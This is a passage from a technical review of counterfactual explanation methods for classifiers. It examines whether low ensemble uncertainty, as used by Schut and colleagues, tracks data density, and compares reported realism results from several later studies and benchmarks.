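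Schut and colleagues rely on Gal and Smith for the link between uncertainty and density, but Gal and Smith's positive result came from HMC, not an ordinary deep ensemble.

Using predictive entropy is partly justified. Disagreement can never exceed predictive entropy, so low predictive entropy guarantees low disagreement. But it guarantees high density only if low disagreement also guarantees high density.

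The last step depends on a short proof. If the target class has probability 1, the loss and the entropy are both zero, their minimum values. The proof assumes that every class always has a positive probability, so a real search can approach this point but never reach it.

Before that point, the loss and the entropy can rank inputs differently. With ten classes, suppose one input has predicted probabilities of 0.90 for the target and 0.10 for one other class, while a second has 0.91 for the target and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. The second input has the lower loss (0.094 compared with 0.105) but the higher entropy (0.50 compared with 0.33).

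This discrepancy matters little at very high confidence. A more serious problem is that both quantities depend only on the class probabilities, so neither ranks inputs by density.

Requiring high confidence can push the search away from the data. In ensemble A from the section on toy problems, all five members eventually favour the same class. Their average confidence in it is 0.72 at a distance of 1 and reaches 0.99 only at a distance of about 15.

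### The search and its safeguards

The algorithm starts from the original input. At each step, it finds the feature with the largest effect on the ensemble's loss and changes it by a fixed amount. For digits, it changes one pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it can change each pixel at most five times. The search stops when the average probability of the target class reaches 0.99 or when it runs out of steps. Users can limit each feature to a permitted range and lock features that nobody can change, such as a house's location.

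Starting from a real input and limiting the range stops the search from going arbitrarily far, which largely removes the problem in the ensemble A example. These limits don't rule out adversarial examples, because those are also close to real inputs. Schut and colleagues adapted the search from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a method for producing adversarial examples.

The threshold of 0.99 requires the members to agree almost unanimously. In an ensemble of 50, if 49 members give the target class a probability of 1, the last must give it at least 0.5. The threshold excludes inputs on which the members are split, but it can still admit inputs on which they are all wrong.

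Adversarial training addresses shared mistakes more directly. Each member also trains on altered copies of the training inputs with their original labels, so it learns to make the same prediction despite the changes. For digits, the alterations were large enough to make an ordinary classifier err 90% of the time. *Clarity* (2022) credits adversarial training with greatly improving the quality of counterfactual images.

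This is probably the strongest of the safeguards against adversarial examples. But it works by changing what the members learn close to the training inputs, and it doesn't make their uncertainty follow density elsewhere.

### The 2021 experiments

Schut and colleagues used MNIST digits, measurements of breast tumour cells, and statistics about Boston suburbs labelled by whether house prices were above the median. Their ensembles had 50 members for digits and 20 for the other two datasets.

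They measured realism with a score called IM1, which relies on the fact that an autoencoder usually reconstructs an input less accurately if it is unlike the training data. IM1 compares an autoencoder trained only on the target class, $AE_{y'}$, with one trained only on the original class, $AE_y$:

$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\lVert x' - AE_{y'}(x')\rVert^2}{\lVert x' - AE_y(x')\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and lower scores are better. Because IM1 is a ratio, it mainly shows which class the counterfactual resembles more. Reconstruction errors of 4 and 5 give a score of 0.8, and so do errors of 40 and 50, even though the second counterfactual is much less like either class.

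As a check, Schut and colleagues compared two related scores, IM1 and IM2, on real digits from the target class and on images from EMNIST, another set of handwritten characters. Only IM1 differed significantly between the two groups, so they left out IM2.

They compared their method with JSMA and with a method by Van Looveren and Klaise that guides the search toward a typical example of the target class. The table gives averages for 100 test inputs over ten runs. The size of the change is the sum of the absolute changes to all features.

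| Dataset | Method | IM1 | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | JSMA | 1.11 | 14.4 |
| MNIST | Van Looveren and Klaise | 1.12 | 47.7 |
| MNIST | Schut and colleagues | 0.98 | 38.3 |
| Breast cancer | JSMA | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Breast cancer | Van Looveren and Klaise | 2.81 | 1.27 |
| Breast cancer | Schut and colleagues | 0.89 | 2.57 |
| Boston housing | JSMA | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| Boston housing | Van Looveren and Klaise | 2.55 | 0.73 |
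| Boston housing | Schut and colleagues | 0.85 | 1.47 |

The new method had the best IM1 score on all three datasets, but it made changes two to three times as large as JSMA's. For digits, though, a score of 0.98 means that the autoencoder for the target class reconstructed the images hardly better than the one for the original class. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the strokes in their images are less smooth than real handwriting, because the search changes single pixels.

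The new method's large advantage over Van Looveren and Klaise's method on the breast cancer data is doubtful. Van Looveren and Klaise had reported a score that was not significantly different from the new method's. Schut and colleagues could not reproduce that score with the original code and settings, even with a test set of the same size.

IM1 for digits improved as the ensemble grew to about 10 members, then levelled off. Adversarial training improved it further but led to changes in more pixels. These results don't show that a larger ensemble or adversarial training helps by making uncertainty follow density, because both could also work by making the members' shared gradients less noisy.

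For the breast cancer data, Schut and colleagues also tested whether predictive entropy could separate real test inputs from artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution. The entropy of a single ordinary network could not separate them, but that of an adversarially trained ensemble of 50 networks clearly did. Because the two models differ in both ensembling and adversarial training, the comparison doesn't show how much the ensemble contributed.

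### Lower uncertainty without more realism

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) compared the method with two others in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. Wachter and colleagues' method tries only to reach the target class while staying close to the original input. REVISE searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, so a separate model of the inputs keeps its counterfactuals realistic.

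They measured implausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to a sample of training inputs from the target class. These are the results for ensembles of five networks, where lower is better:

| Ensemble and dataset | Closeness only | Schut and colleagues | REVISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, California house prices | 1.13 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary, credit records | 0.95 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
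| Joint energy, California house prices | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.59 |

For the ordinary ensemble on house prices, Schut and colleagues' method produced counterfactuals with an uncertainty of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the search for closeness alone, but they were no more realistic. On the credit records, they were less realistic. These results are direct evidence against using low uncertainty in place of high density.

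The test used a modified version of the original method. The ensembles had five members instead of 20 or 50, and each search continued until the gradients were close to zero instead of stopping at 99% confidence. The uncertainty score came instead from conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of possible labels. A larger set indicates more uncertainty.

Results on digits were better. With a single ordinary network, the method's implausibility was 0.303, nearly the same as REVISE's 0.301 and better than the 0.344 for closeness alone. With a convolutional network, it had the best average, 0.289, though results varied a lot between runs. Neither network was an ensemble. In one example with an ordinary network, the method turned a 9 into a "7" that looked like an adversarial example.

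The method also had the lowest implausibility on a toy dataset of two circles, but the measure is misleading there. The centre of a ring of radius 1 is on average 1 away from the points on the ring, while a point on the ring is on average about 1.27 away from them. The empty centre therefore scores as more plausible than the data.

The "joint energy" row in the table is for an ensemble whose members learned to model the inputs as well as the labels. Altmeyer and colleagues also tried keeping counterfactuals in regions where a model's own learned density was high. On the house-price data, this reduced implausibility to 0.69 for the joint energy ensemble but raised it to 1.94 for the ordinary one. A model can guide the search toward realistic inputs only if it has learned where those inputs lie, which ordinary classification training does not require.

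Altmeyer and colleagues nevertheless argue that a separate generative model can hide a classifier's faults, because it can produce a convincing counterfactual even if the classifier has learned something strange. They think an explanation should be realistic only to the extent that the classifier has learned realistic patterns. An unrealistic counterfactual can therefore be useful to someone checking a classifier, though not to a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) draws on their view and trains classifiers so that realistic counterfactuals also describe the classifiers accurately.

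### Adding the epistemic term back

If predictive entropy loses too much by combining epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, one could minimise epistemic uncertainty separately. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) did this on nine tabular datasets in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote a separate objective for each desired property of a counterfactual. One objective only maximises the probability of the target class, as Schut and colleagues do. Another, for plausibility, also requires epistemic uncertainty to be close to zero. Others require low aleatoric uncertainty, or low uncertainty throughout a small neighbourhood of the counterfactual.

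They used three kinds of ensemble, each with 20 networks: a standard deep ensemble, one with adversarial training, and DARE, which regularises the members' weights to get more reliable uncertainty. They scored plausibility by the distance to the nearest real example, where lower is better. In each pair below, the first number is for maximising class probability alone, and the second is for also requiring low epistemic uncertainty:

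| Dataset | Deep ensemble | Adversarial ensemble | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 7.43, 7.44 | 65.1, 51.7 | 13.8, 31.6 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5.50, 5.50 | 11.8, 11.8 | 7.92, 9.96 |
| Diabetes | 1.38, 1.38 | 3.97, 3.97 | 2.64, 1.31 |
| FICO (credit) | 3.80, 3.80 | 9.12, 9.08 | 3.48, 6.84 |
| Titanic passengers | 31.9, 31.9 | 66.0, 66.0 | 63.9, 5.03 |

The extra requirement made almost no difference for the standard deep ensemble. Sokol and colleagues explain that the ensemble's members were too similar, so epistemic uncertainty was already close to zero nearly everywhere. This supports dropping the separate term because it could add almost no information about where the data were, which is a different reason from the one in the 2021 proof.

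The adversarial ensemble also gave similar results for most objectives. On seven of the nine datasets, maximising class probability led to counterfactuals farther from real examples with this ensemble than with the standard one. This seems to conflict with the improvement Schut and colleagues found, but they used a different score and limited how far each feature could move, whereas the algorithm Sokol and colleagues describe has no such limits. An adversarially trained ensemble may need a larger change before it becomes confident, and without limits the search can make that change in an unrealistic direction.

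DARE's uncertainty did affect the search. Sokol and colleagues report that, across all nine datasets combined, the objectives based on epistemic uncertainty were best for plausibility. But requiring low epistemic uncertainty brought counterfactuals closer to real examples on only three of the nine. On two of those three, average confidence in the target class also fell, from 97% to 64% for diabetes and from nearly 100% to 56% for Titanic. Some of the gain may therefore come from searches that stopped before clearly reaching the target class.

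They then built two complete search methods, one based only on uncertainty and one that also penalises distance from the original input. The table shows the distance to the nearest real example for the standard deep ensemble, with average confidence in brackets. DiCE is an established method that looks for a varied set of counterfactuals and does not use uncertainty.

| Dataset | Uncertainty only | Uncertainty and distance | DiCE |
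|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6.85 (98%) | 1.67 (57%) | 0.00 (57%) |
| Diabetes | 2.61 (98%) | 0.25 (64%) | 0.78 (62%) |
| FICO | 4.72 (97%) | 1.78 (76%) | 1.91 (66%) |
| Titanic | 37.0 (98%) | 1.96 (98%) | 0.00 (62%) |

On the first three datasets, the more realistic counterfactuals were also the less confident ones, as we would expect if requiring confidence pushes the search away from the data. For Titanic, both uncertainty-based searches reached 98% confidence, but one ended about 19 times as far from real examples as the other. Realistic inputs with high confidence evidently existed, but searching for low uncertainty alone did not find them. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the version with the distance penalty is highly competitive with established methods. Much of its realism seems to come from the penalty, at least with the standard ensemble.

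### Comparisons with explicit density models

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest recent benchmark, with 14 counterfactual methods and 18 datasets. It measures realism with a normalising flow, a neural network that gives each input an explicit density. The flow learns a separate density for each class, so its score estimates p(x′ | y′), the quantity that Schut and colleagues wanted to maximise.

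Among methods that explain individual decisions, PPCEF and CCHVAE nearly always reached the target class, and their counterfactuals had high density. Both model the inputs, PPCEF with a normalising flow that it uses in its search and CCHVAE with a variational autoencoder. CADEX, which adapts adversarial examples, made the smallest changes, but its counterfactuals had lower density.

None of the 14 methods uses ensemble uncertainty, so the benchmark can't show where the method of Schut and colleagues would rank. PPCEF also has an advantage because its search and the evaluation use the same kind of density model.

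The benchmark weakens the argument that a separate model of the inputs slows the search. CCHVAE averaged 11.7 seconds, the fastest of the seven methods that Furman and colleagues compared for individual classification decisions. The method of Van Looveren and Klaise, the main competitor in the 2021 experiments, was the slowest at 474 seconds.

Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the ensemble with a density model for tabular data. Some methods look for counterfactuals that several classifiers would all accept, which requires training and querying those classifiers. Tan and colleagues instead train a network to distinguish real data from noise and use the resulting density score to steer the search away from sparse regions, where classifiers tend to disagree. More of the resulting counterfactuals remained valid under other classifiers, and the search needed far fewer queries than the ensemble-based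 methods. The comparison measured robustness to a change of classifier and did not test whether the counterfactuals were realistic.

Explicit density models have problems too. *PAR* (2026) criticises methods that check for outliers only after the search, but notes that kernel density estimates work poorly when there are many features and handle categorical features badly. Requiring a counterfactual to lie within the outer boundary of the data is not enough, because that region can contain inputs of very low density.

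Studies also differ in how they score realism. Sokol and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest real example, while *CONFEX* (2025) uses the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its neighbours are. An exact copy of an unusual training example gets a perfect score on the distance measure, but the local outlier factor may flag it as isolated, and a density model may give it a low density.
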